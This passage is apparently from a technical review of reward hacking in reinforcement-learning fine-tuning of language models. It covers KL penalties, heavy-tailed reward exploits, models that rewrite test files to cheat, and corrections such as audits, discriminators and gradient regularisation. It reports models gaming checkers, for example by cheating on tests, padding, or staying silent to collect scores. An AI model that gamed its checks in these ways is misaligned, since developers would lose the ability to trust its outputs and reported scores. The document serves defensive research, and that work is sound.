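| 0.25 | 3.5% | <0.1% | 96.5% | 1.03 |

Good summaries become less common at every β. As β falls, an output gains probability only while its score is above the current average. The average starts at 1.2 and good summaries score 1, so they lose probability from the start. Even a generator that invented a detail every time would have a KL of only log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. The earlier bound on an exploit's probability does not help, because it exceeds 100% for any KL budget above about 0.5 nats. A tighter constraint can only bring the generator back to the reference model, which invents details 30% of the time.

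Ordinary test suites can reward errors that a model already makes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small code models on 250 Python tasks with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each model and looked for programs that passed these tests but failed a much larger set. For the main model, this audit flagged 77 tasks. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow over 400 training steps in any of the three models. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the same wrong output was at least as common before training as after, among programs that passed the small test set but failed the larger one.

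These runs had no KL penalty, but one would have had little effect, because the models were repeating errors they already made before this training. The damage was also small. In a manual audit of the main model, only about half of the rewarded failures were really wrong programs, and on new tasks the model scored only 0.2 points lower than a copy trained with the larger test set.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also put an exploit into the reference model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a file of tests, which the models could rewrite so that any answer passed. They collected demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, and the filter could not remove them because it relied on the same tests. After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost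 never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate above 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero after the same training.

If 1.2% of the outputs in the fine-tuning data cheat, the fine-tuned model might learn to cheat at the same rate. With that model as the reference, cheating every time would add only 4.4 nats to the KL divergence. Using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference would increase the KL penalty for the exploit, but it would also penalise the useful habits that fine-tuning taught.

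Even if the demonstrations contain no exploits, the reference model may still produce some. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference model only imitates the people whose text it learned from. Suppose those people never do something, but the reference model does it 1% of the time. Measured over the people's text, the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A generator identical to the reference model has zero KL divergence from it, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

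Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must allow for reward-maximising behaviour in unprecedented situations. They analyse an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. One of these programs imitates people until something unprecedented happens and then maximises reward. It is only a little longer than a program that always imitates people, and it fits all the past data equally well, so more data does not reduce its relative weight. When something unprecedented happens, a generator can follow this program while its KL divergence from the predictor stays within a limit set by the program's extra length. Nobody can build the ideal predictor, so their theorem does not show how large the effect is in real language models.

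A KL penalty can preserve an exploit that training would otherwise remove. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the share of errors among accepted answers from about 13% to 2.5%. The model used the same weights for all the problems, so when the checker rejected a wrong answer on one problem, the update also made that answer less likely on the others. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the error share stayed at its starting level and accuracy ended at 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty.

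The effect reversed when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. In that case GRPO raised the error share by 66 percentage points, so holding the generator to the reference model's proportions would have been much better. The penalty therefore helps only when the reference model's proportions are better than those training would reach without it.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, one right and one wrong, and a second standard of correctness reverses their roles. The checker's verdicts and the whole training record would be the same under both standards. A KL penalty uses only the generator, the reference model and the checker, so its updates would be the same too. An update that makes errors rarer under one standard would therefore make correct answers rarer under the other. This means no setting of the penalty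 can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers, although a setting may achieve this in a particular run.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A checker can be accurate on nearly everything the reference model writes but give a few outputs enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues show that the average score can then rise without limit at almost no KL. The result depends on whether the scores are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of a score above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential:

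$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,P(r>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0$$

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A distribution in which scores above *t* have probability 1/*t*² is heavy-tailed.

Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target *M*, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some other distribution has a mean above *M* and stays within the limit. To construct it, choose a high threshold *t*, raise the combined probability of all scores above *t* to *c*/*t*, and scale down the rest. Each of the favoured scores is above *t*, so together they contribute at least *c* to the mean. The KL cost is roughly

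$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so this cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose scores start at 1 and the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*², which gives a mean of 2. A score above 10,000 then has probability one in 100 million. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds about 20 to the mean, because scores above any threshold in this distribution average twice the threshold, so those above 10,000 average 20,000.

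| Threshold | Probability above it, reference | Probability above it, new | Rise in mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 |

At β = 1, the generator in the middle row scores 20 points higher and incurs a penalty of 0.01. The other 99.9% of its outputs are the same mixture as before, so true quality hardly changes. No generator is optimal here, because the constant *Z* in the formula for the optimum is infinite at every β. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for cases where the score becomes arbitrarily high but true quality is no better than the reference model's.

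The team also produced the failure in real training by adding an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score. They trained Pythia 1B using PPO and a controller with a target KL of 0.5. The model eventually filled its answers with "the", and the reward passed one billion. An adaptive penalty can increase far too slowly to counter scores like these. Ziegler and colleagues' rule raises β by at most 2% per batch, so a billionfold increase would take more than 1,000 batches.

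Light-tailed errors can be harmless. Theorem 4 treats the checker's score as true quality plus an error, where both are light-tailed, the two are independent and quality has no upper limit. As β falls towards zero, the average true quality of the optimal generator then grows without limit. The formula for the optimum shows why, since

$$e^{(\text{quality}+\text{error})/\beta}=e^{\text{quality}/\beta}\times e^{\text{error}/\beta}$$

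If the error is independent of quality, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so renormalising the probabilities cancels it. Quality then improves exactly as it would with a perfect checker. This argument requires *Z* to be finite at every β, which holds for normal distributions but not exponential ones.

The weak point is the assumption that the checker's errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the checker makes errors only on mediocre outputs, those with quality between −1 and 1. Even if these errors average zero, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs if the errors vary enough. Kwa and colleagues describe such a case, with an error variance of 4. As β falls, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the highest-scoring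 outputs tend to be at the upper edge of the mediocre range. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models for heavy tails. Scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha were ambiguous on random tokens but looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Samples of this size give little information about events as rare as one in a million, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores.

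Writing the best sequence 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The paper gives the resulting rise in average score as 0.02571, but the product it shows, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), is 0.0190. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses would produce the same KL divergence. The search did not cover every sequence, but it found no sign of an enormous score at a low KL divergence.

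A simpler defence is to limit the score. If the checker in the table capped every score at 10, the change in the middle row would raise the mean by about 0.008 instead of 20. Pass-or-fail checkers already have such a limit. The cap must apply to each output, because if it applied only to the average, the generator could still reach it through a few enormous scores. GRPO's normalisation has a similar effect, since no response in a group of eight can have an advantage above about 2.65, however high its score.

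A cap on the reward can introduce errors when extreme values are accurate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one if the reward treated them alike. A cap also doesn't prevent exploits within the permitted range, such as the invented details that scored 2.

### Averages that hide a large change

Training logs often show KL per token, averaged over a batch. Even a small value of 0.01 nats adds up to 20 nats over a response of 2,000 tokens. That is enough for the trained model to always produce a kind of response that the reference model produces with probability e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion.

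The change can also be concentrated in a few tokens. If the first 20 tokens contribute 1 nat each and the remaining 1,980 contribute nothing, the average is still 0.01 nats per token. Those first tokens can shape the rest of the response. For instance, once a generator has begun to list examples instead of giving a rule, the reference model may also assign high probability to continuing the list.

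Cohen and colleagues demonstrated such an exploit with a conversation between a teacher and a student. The generator wrote the teacher's lines, the language model Mixtral wrote the student's, and a classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1. An empty reply scored 0.5 and used very few tokens, so a silent teacher could collect many of these scores before the conversation reached its 256-token limit.

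The generator had a fixed KL budget for each conversation, measured against Mixtral as the reference model. With 20 nats, or about 0.08 per token, it used most of the budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the generator forced silence less reliably but still used nearly all its budget on the attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained teacher better in about 89% of comparisons at 20 nats and 85% at 10 nats.

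The average KL per token was even less informative in longer conversations. When the team kept the total KL budget fixed and allowed more tokens, the average fell, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The experiment was small, with three runs at each budget after the team discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned little. Even so, dividing a fixed total by more tokens always lowers the average, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

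A generator that learns to pad its answers also dilutes the KL per token. If an exploit adds 20 nats of KL and the response grows from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, its contribution to the KL per token halves although the exploit is unchanged.

Averaging over prompts can also hide exploits. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit once in 10,000 outputs, and training makes it certain on 2% of prompts while leaving the rest unchanged. The KL is 9.2 nats on each affected prompt, but the mean over all prompts is only 0.18. Errors are often concentrated in this way, as they were on Zhang's flagged tasks. In their formal analysis, Cohen and colleagues limit the largest KL that any sequence of observations could produce, instead of the average. For a language model, the equivalent would be a separate limit for each prompt.

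### Signs in a training run

Because the training record alone cannot reveal which accepted outputs are wrong, its patterns can only tell developers where to audit.

| Possible failure | Pattern in the log | Outputs to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit common in the reference model | Low KL even on the affected prompts | Accepted outputs from before training |
| Heavy-tailed scores | Mean score rises much more than the median | The highest-scoring outputs |
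| Large change in a few tokens | Low KL per token, high KL per response | Responses with the largest total log-ratios |
| A few exploited prompts | Low mean KL, with very high values on some prompts | Outputs for those prompts |

In the heavy-tailed example, when the probability of a score above 10,000 reaches 0.001, the mean rises from 2 to 22 but the median stays at about 1.41. The average also varies widely between batches, because a batch of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no such score. Developers can rescore saved outputs with a cap, for example at the highest score in a large sample from the reference model. If most of the improvement in the mean disappears, a few extreme scores produced it.

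Plotting the log-ratio at each position of a long response shows where the KL comes from. A few large values near the start suggest a switch to a different kind of answer, as in the silent conversations. Small values throughout are more consistent with a general change of style, although padding can produce the same pattern. A harmless change of style can produce a total of 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, so a high total does not prove an exploit.

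Developers also need to compare the share of errors among accepted answers on each prompt with its starting value on that prompt. As shown earlier, the share across all prompts combined can rise even if it stays the same on every prompt, which would raise a false alarm. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, moving to the KL-constrained optimum raised the combined share by 5.7 percentage points in this way.

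An exploit that is common from the start may produce no unusual pattern, so developers have to look for it in outputs from before training. They cannot tell from its initial frequency when it will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the outputs used one. Some models that exploited a loophole more often at the start took longer to reach that point. For the same starting model, the timing changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings, so developers who find no exploit early in one run still have to check later in that run and in the next one.

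## Corrections that add what the checker lacks

A KL penalty contains no information about which accepted outputs are wrong, whatever the value of β. Some corrections get this information from audits, example answers or newly labelled outputs. Others add no labels and rely on an assumption about where the checker is likely to be accurate.

### The limits of a checker's feedback

Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training against a pass-or-fail checker cannot, in general, show whether any accepted outputs are wrong. Such a record contains every prompt, output and verdict, and the generator's weights and gradients at each step.

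The proof compares two situations with the same checker and generator. In the first, every accepted output is correct. In the second, some accepted outputs are errors. If a run in each situation starts with the same weights and uses the same random choices, both runs sample the same outputs, receive the same verdicts and make the same update, so they begin the next step with the same weights. Their records therefore stay identical however long training lasts. An alarm calculated from the record must go off in both situations or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm in the first or misses the errors in the second.

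Knowing that errors exist does not help to find them. As in the earlier argument about KL penalties, reversing the labels of all accepted outputs gives a second standard that fits the record equally well and also implies that errors exist. A guess about a particular output is right under one standard and wrong under the other, so the chance of a mistake is at least 50% under at least one of them. For the same reason, no method that guides training using only the record, even a randomised one, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

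In an appendix, Moya and colleagues work out what a KL penalty does guarantee. Exact gradient ascent never lowers its own objective, which is the acceptance rate *p* minus β times the divergence *K*. If training starts at the reference model, then

$$K\le\frac{p-p_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}\le\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}$$

In the two-digit task, where the starting model passed 69.5% of the time, β = 0.01 would only limit the divergence to 30.5 nats. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that errors change by at most 10 percentage points if *K* is at most 0.02, which takes a β of about 15. That β would also keep correct answers from rising by more than 10 points.

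The limits apply to guarantees that hold for every standard compatible with the checker's verdicts. A developer who knows something about the task can rule out many of these standards. For example, a developer who knows that a list of trains is not a rule can write a monitor that finds such lists in the record. The proofs also assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, but the limits remain without this assumption because dropping it only adds possible standards.

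### Projected audit correction

An audit label rules out every standard that disagrees with it. Moya and colleagues use such labels to correct each training update:

1. The generator samples a batch and the checker scores it. The developers audit each accepted output with a fixed probability ρ.
2. From the audited errors, the training code estimates *h*, the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. Each audited error counts 1/ρ times, to make up for the errors that nobody audited.
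3. From the checker's verdicts on the whole batch, the code estimates *g*, the gradient of the acceptance rate.
4. The code removes from *h* the part that points along *g*:

$$v=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

5. The code takes the ordinary GRPO step, then moves the weights in the direction −*v* by about the same distance.

The projection in step 4 protects correct answers. Moving against *h* makes errors rarer, but it may also make correct answers rarer, because the generator uses the same weights for both. Moving against *v* leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, at least for a small step. Accepted outputs are either correct or errors, so any probability the errors lose must go to correct answers.

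Suppose a generator has only two weights, with *g* = (3, 0) and *h* = (1, 1). The gradient of the probability of correct answers is then *g* − *h* = (2, −1). The table gives the rate at which each probability changes.

| Movement | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along *g*, the checker's own update | +6 | +3 | +9 |
| Against *h*, without projection | −1 | −2 | −3 |
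| Against *v*, with projection | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The checker's update raises errors at a rate of 3, so the projected correction needs a weight λ above 3 before errors fall. With a smaller weight, errors still grow, but more slowly. When the unprojected correction has a weight of 1, the combined update is *g* − *h*, which is the gradient for training directly on correct answers.

Moya and colleagues prove a bound on *q*, the share of accepted outputs that are errors, for exact gradients and audits that cover every error the generator produces:

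$$q(t)\;\le\;L+(q_0-L)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t},\qquad L=\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

Here *q*₀ is the initial share of errors, *D* is an upper limit on the checker's pressure towards errors, and κ measures how much of *h* remains after the projection. The bound moves exponentially from *q*₀ to *L*, the share of errors that continued pressure from the checker can sustain. If *h* points almost exactly along *g*, κ is close to zero and the correction has little effect.

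The team tested the method on the two-digit task, in which GRPO had replaced nearly all correct answers with copied hints.

| Method | Share of accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With projection | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Without projection | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
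| With projection | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| With projection | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs kept almost all of the improvement and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result, so most of the benefit came from the audit labels. With full auditing, runs with the projection reached 85.0% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for runs without the projection. A useful further comparison would be plain GRPO with zero reward for every error an audit finds.

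The task also made auditing easy. A program supplied exact labels, and nearly all errors were of one kind, so each label helped predict the others. Where a checker has many unrelated flaws, developers would probably need many more labels. Rare exploits are even harder to catch. If a run produces 1,000 accepted outputs per step and developers audit a quarter of them, they will see an exploit that makes up one in 10,000 accepted outputs about once every 40 steps. By the time it reaches 1%, they will see two or three examples per step. The correction is better at reversing the spread of an exploit than at preventing its first appearance.

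Auditing fewer outputs also makes the estimate noisier. At ρ = 0.01, a single audited error counts 100 times, so one unlucky batch can push the weights in the wrong direction. Grift, a method that Moya and colleagues cite, may need less labelling because it groups outputs by their gradients and labels each group by inspecting examples.

If the checker rejects some correct answers, the projection's guarantee weakens. Correct answers that the checker accepts may become more common while those it rejects disappear, and total correctness can fall.

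### A discriminator trained on demonstrations

Example answers are another source of information about the intended standard. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use them to train a *discriminator*, a second model that estimates the probability that an output is one of the examples and not the generator's own work. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies this estimate by the checker's verdict:

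$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[\text{pass}]\times D(\phi(y),x)$$

The function φ selects which features of the output the discriminator receives. A rejected output gets a reward of 0, and an accepted output gets one between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it resembles the examples. The discriminator trains alongside the generator, so it learns to recognise whatever the generator currently overproduces.

An ideal discriminator gives an output the value

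$$D=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi}$$

where ρ is now the output's probability among the examples and π its probability under the generator. Suppose 10% of the examples cheat. If the generator cheats 90% of the time, a cheating answer earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest correct answer earns 0.9. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model charges the same amount for an exploit however common it becomes, apart from the change in the generator's own probability inside the logarithm. VARL's reward for the exploit falls ninefold relative to honest answers.

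Damani and colleagues tested VARL on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues in which the model can rewrite the tests. The examples came from o4-mini, not from people, and 10% of them contained cheating. Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to what training on the uncorrupted tests achieved. Ordinary training against the flawed tests made the model cheat on nearly every problem.

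Cheating rose briefly around step 30 of the VARL run and then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it was common. The formula suggests that the examples may have contributed to the rise. When the generator cheats only 1% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, because cheating is more common among the examples than in the generator's output. The formula also predicts that cheating should settle near 10%, but the reported rate was about 1%, so the real discriminator scored cheating lower than an ideal one would.

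The team also compared VARL with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, where cheating stayed above 96% at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty works token by token and that a cheating answer can reuse many of the reference model's usual tokens. But these values of β were also very small. If the fine-tuned model had learned to cheat as often as its training examples did, cheating every time would add only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.023 points at β = 0.01. The comparison shows that a light penalty fails on this task, but it doesn't show whether a heavier one would.

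Multiplying the verdict by the discriminator's estimate, rather than adding them, matters when the exploit is easy to recognise. With addition, an accepted exploit with an estimate of 0.02 would earn 1.02, more than any honest failure. With multiplication, it earns 0.02. The sum did much worse than the product on Countdown-Code, but the two performed about equally on a bug-fixing task.

VARL can also preserve qualities that the checker does not measure. In bug fixing, where the examples were human repairs, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. It also kept edits about as small as people's, while ordinary reinforcement learning rewrote whole programs. In story writing, more than half of the stories from ordinary reinforcement learning had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL stayed much closer to the human mix and raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to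 22%, a slightly smaller gain than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When the generator exploits the discriminator

The discriminator is also a learned checker, and a generator can exploit it. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length. The generator adjusted the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adapted, and story length swung widely during training. The team had more success when another language model first reduced each story to a description of its plot, style and tone.

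Retraining the discriminator offers some protection against this kind of exploit. If the generator finds a phrase that the discriminator mistakes for a sign of human writing, the phrase will soon appear far more often in the generator's outputs than in the examples, and the discriminator can learn to penalise it. This works only if the selected features include the exploit. On Countdown-Code, the discriminator received the solution and test files but not the generator's reasoning. That was enough because the cheating took place in the test file, but the discriminator would have missed an exploit confined to the reasoning.

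The discriminator also doesn't measure correctness well. When the team removed the checker and trained on the discriminator's reward alone, accuracy at bug fixing did not improve. An invented name in a summary may look just like a real one, so VARL might do little about the small factual errors that Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted. It may also discourage a correct method that is absent from the examples. VARL is therefore best suited to exploits that visibly change the output and rarely occur in the examples. Even then, training a generator and a discriminator together can be unstable, and the team's engineering reduced this instability but did not eliminate it.

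### Gradient regularisation

*Gradient regularisation*, which Ackermann and colleagues propose as a replacement for the KL penalty, uses no new labels. It penalises the size of the training gradient:

$$F=J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

*J* is the average score from the checker, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The training code computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the real update. This favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the score.

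In theory, penalising the gradient leads training to flat maxima, where the generator rarely writes two similar outputs with very different scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar outputs, a large difference in score between them must be a checker error, so avoiding such differences avoids those errors. The proof assumes a continuous range of outputs with normally distributed variation, which text does not have. The assumption about true quality is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

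The measurements support the method better than the proof does. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty separately on general instructions from AlpacaFarm. The table gives win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Task and Qwen2.5 model | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
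| Instructions, 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 0.5B | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 1.5B | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics with a judge, 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a judge, 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did better in every row. The results with a language-model judge are the most relevant to accepted errors, because the score and true accuracy came from different sources in that experiment. For general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so the evaluation could not detect a bias common to both. When the team repeated the instruction experiment with other reward models, the advantage of gradient regularisation was largest with the weaker ones. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

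Gradient regularisation made each step about 1% longer in mathematics training on eight GH200 processors. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation and 0.06 seconds without it. The method needs no reference model in memory.

The penalty treats correct answers and accepted errors alike. Suppose a single weight controls the probability *p* of a strategy that the checker accepts, and the checker rejects everything else. The penalty then multiplies each update by

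$$1-2\gamma\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

While the strategy is rarer than 50%, the penalty slows its growth, or reverses it if γ is large enough, whether the strategy is an exploit or a newly discovered correct method. Moya and colleagues show the same ambiguity in a simulation with two equally common groups of accepted outputs. With γ = 16, one group became rarer at first and the other more common, which would be ideal if the shrinking group were the errors and harmful if it were the correct answers. If a checker accepted everything, both the gradient and the correction would be zero, however many outputs were wrong.

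Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the checker may have flat regions where it is wrong, and that the method could then cause exploitation, though they saw no such case in their experiments. A fluent habit that can be worded in many ways, such as self-praise, seems a plausible candidate, since rewording it would barely change the score. In their runs with a language-model judge and no regularisation, the gradient grew when exploitation began, so a sudden rise is a useful reason to audit. A small gradient is weaker evidence that the checker is not being exploited.

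### A chi-squared penalty on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption, that the checker's score correlates with true quality on the reference model's outputs. Let *r* be this correlation, and let each σ be a standard deviation under the reference model. They prove that

$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

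The bound follows from splitting the standardised score into two parts, *r* times the standardised quality and an error uncorrelated with quality. The error averages zero under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the generator can raise this average by at most the error's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Any gain in score beyond that limit must come from quality.

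The bound is close to the actual change in the earlier example, where good text, poor text and an exploit score 1, 0 and 5. The exploit makes up 0.01% of the reference model's outputs, so *r* is 0.986. At the KL-constrained optimum for β = 1, the bound guarantees that the share of good text rises by at least 5.4 percentage points, and the actual rise is 5.5. At β = 0.5, the bound allows a loss of up to 15.7 points, and the actual loss is the same to one decimal place.

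To maximise the guaranteed gain, the generator maximises

$$\text{average score}-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\text{score}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

In the example, λ is 0.05 and the optimum has 99.5% good text and 0.5% exploits. With any KL penalty, the share of good text is at most 95.6%. The chi-squared term limits the rare exploit, as it does in chi-squared preference optimisation.

Estimating *r* is difficult because it requires labels of true quality. A small audit of reference outputs would probably miss an exploit as rare as this one. Score and quality would then match perfectly in the sample, so the estimate of *r* would be 1, the formula would set λ to zero, and the exploit would take over the generator's output completely. Developers should therefore treat a λ estimated from a small sample as a minimum.

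The choice of what to compare matters more when an agent acts over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states that the two models reach rather than the actions they choose in each state. They use the *occupancy measure*, the share of time spent in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a generator that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step eventually produced dangerously different glucose levels, but a penalty on actions registered only a small change. Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure directly for a large task, so the team trained a discriminator to tell the two models' states apart and used it to estimate the penalty.

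The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
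| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Much of this gain came from comparing visited states. In glucose control, a KL penalty on visited states and actions scored −48.9, nearly as good as the chi-squared version. In pandemic response, a KL penalty on visited states alone gave the best result, −10.24.

A chatbot that writes one response to each prompt has no later states, so the method reduces to a chi-squared penalty on outputs. This penalty scored 16.94 on a larger reward model used as a stand-in for true quality, compared with 16.81 for a KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Each penalty was also set to the strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers would have to find by auditing. The case for replacing KL is therefore much stronger for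 agents than for single responses.

### Ensembles and retraining

Developers can also improve the checker. An *ensemble* scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, for instance by taking the average or the minimum. Suppose three reward models all give good text a score of 1, but one gives the exploit a 5 and the other two give it 0. The exploit's average score is 1.67. At β = 0.25, it makes up about 0.2% of the optimal generator's outputs, compared with 99.9% when the faulty reward model is the only checker. Taking the minimum instead would make it rarer still.

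If all three reward models give the exploit a 5, the ensemble changes nothing. Adding more reward models trained on the same comparisons therefore removes the quirks of individual models but leaves the labellers' biases in place. Moya and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues on combining reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring, but not for generation.

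Wide disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is also useful for choosing which outputs to audit. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may all be making the same mistake.

*Retraining* the checker on the generator's current outputs addresses a common cause of over-optimisation, which is that the generator now writes text unlike anything in the checker's data. Developers sample new outputs, have people label them, update the checker and continue training, so the checker is no longer fixed. The labels must come from outside because labels from the old checker would repeat its mistakes. They must also be correct. Retraining did not stop Ziegler and colleagues' summariser from copying sentences, because the labellers accepted copying.

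Retraining, like auditing, can miss an exploit until it becomes common. If people label 1,000 new outputs per round, an exploit that makes up one in 10,000 outputs will appear in about one round in ten. Once it makes up a quarter of the outputs, each round will contain about 250 examples. VARL's discriminator retrains continuously, but cheating still rose for a while before the discriminator suppressed it. Shorter rounds reduce the delay but require more frequent labelling, and Ackermann and colleagues cite this expense as a reason to look for alternatives.

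Retraining also gives the generator some influence over the checker, because people label the generator's outputs. If the generator stops writing a certain kind of answer, the new data will contain no examples of it, and the checker may become less accurate on such answers. Moya and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan on this feedback between training the generator and retraining the checker. Keeping the older comparisons in the training data is a simple precaution.

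### Choosing a correction

| Correction | What it adds | Main cost | Failure it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected audit correction | Correctness labels for accepted outputs | Audits throughout training | Accepted errors that have begun to spread | Exploits too rare for the audits to find |
| VARL | Example answers | Collecting examples, training a second model | Exploits that look unlike the examples | Errors that look like the examples |
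| Gradient regularisation | An assumption that quality changes gradually | A second gradient calculation | Sharp peaks in the checker's score | Broad regions where the checker is wrong |
| χ² penalty on visited states | An assumed correlation between score and quality | A discriminator, and labels to estimate the correlation | Outputs or states that were rare under the reference model | Exploits common in the reference model |
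| Ensemble | Further scores with partly different errors | Training and running several checkers | Errors peculiar to one checker | Errors that all the checkers share |
| Retraining | Labels for the generator's new outputs | Repeated labelling | Text unlike the checker's original data | Faults that the labellers miss |

The experiments used different tasks, checkers and models, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains. It is better to choose a method based on the kind of failure. If developers find a common exploit in an audit before training, they need labels that distinguish it from correct answers, because staying close to the reference model would preserve it. If they find nothing, an ensemble or gradient regularisation may reduce the risk with modest overhead, but they still need later audits to check whether it worked.

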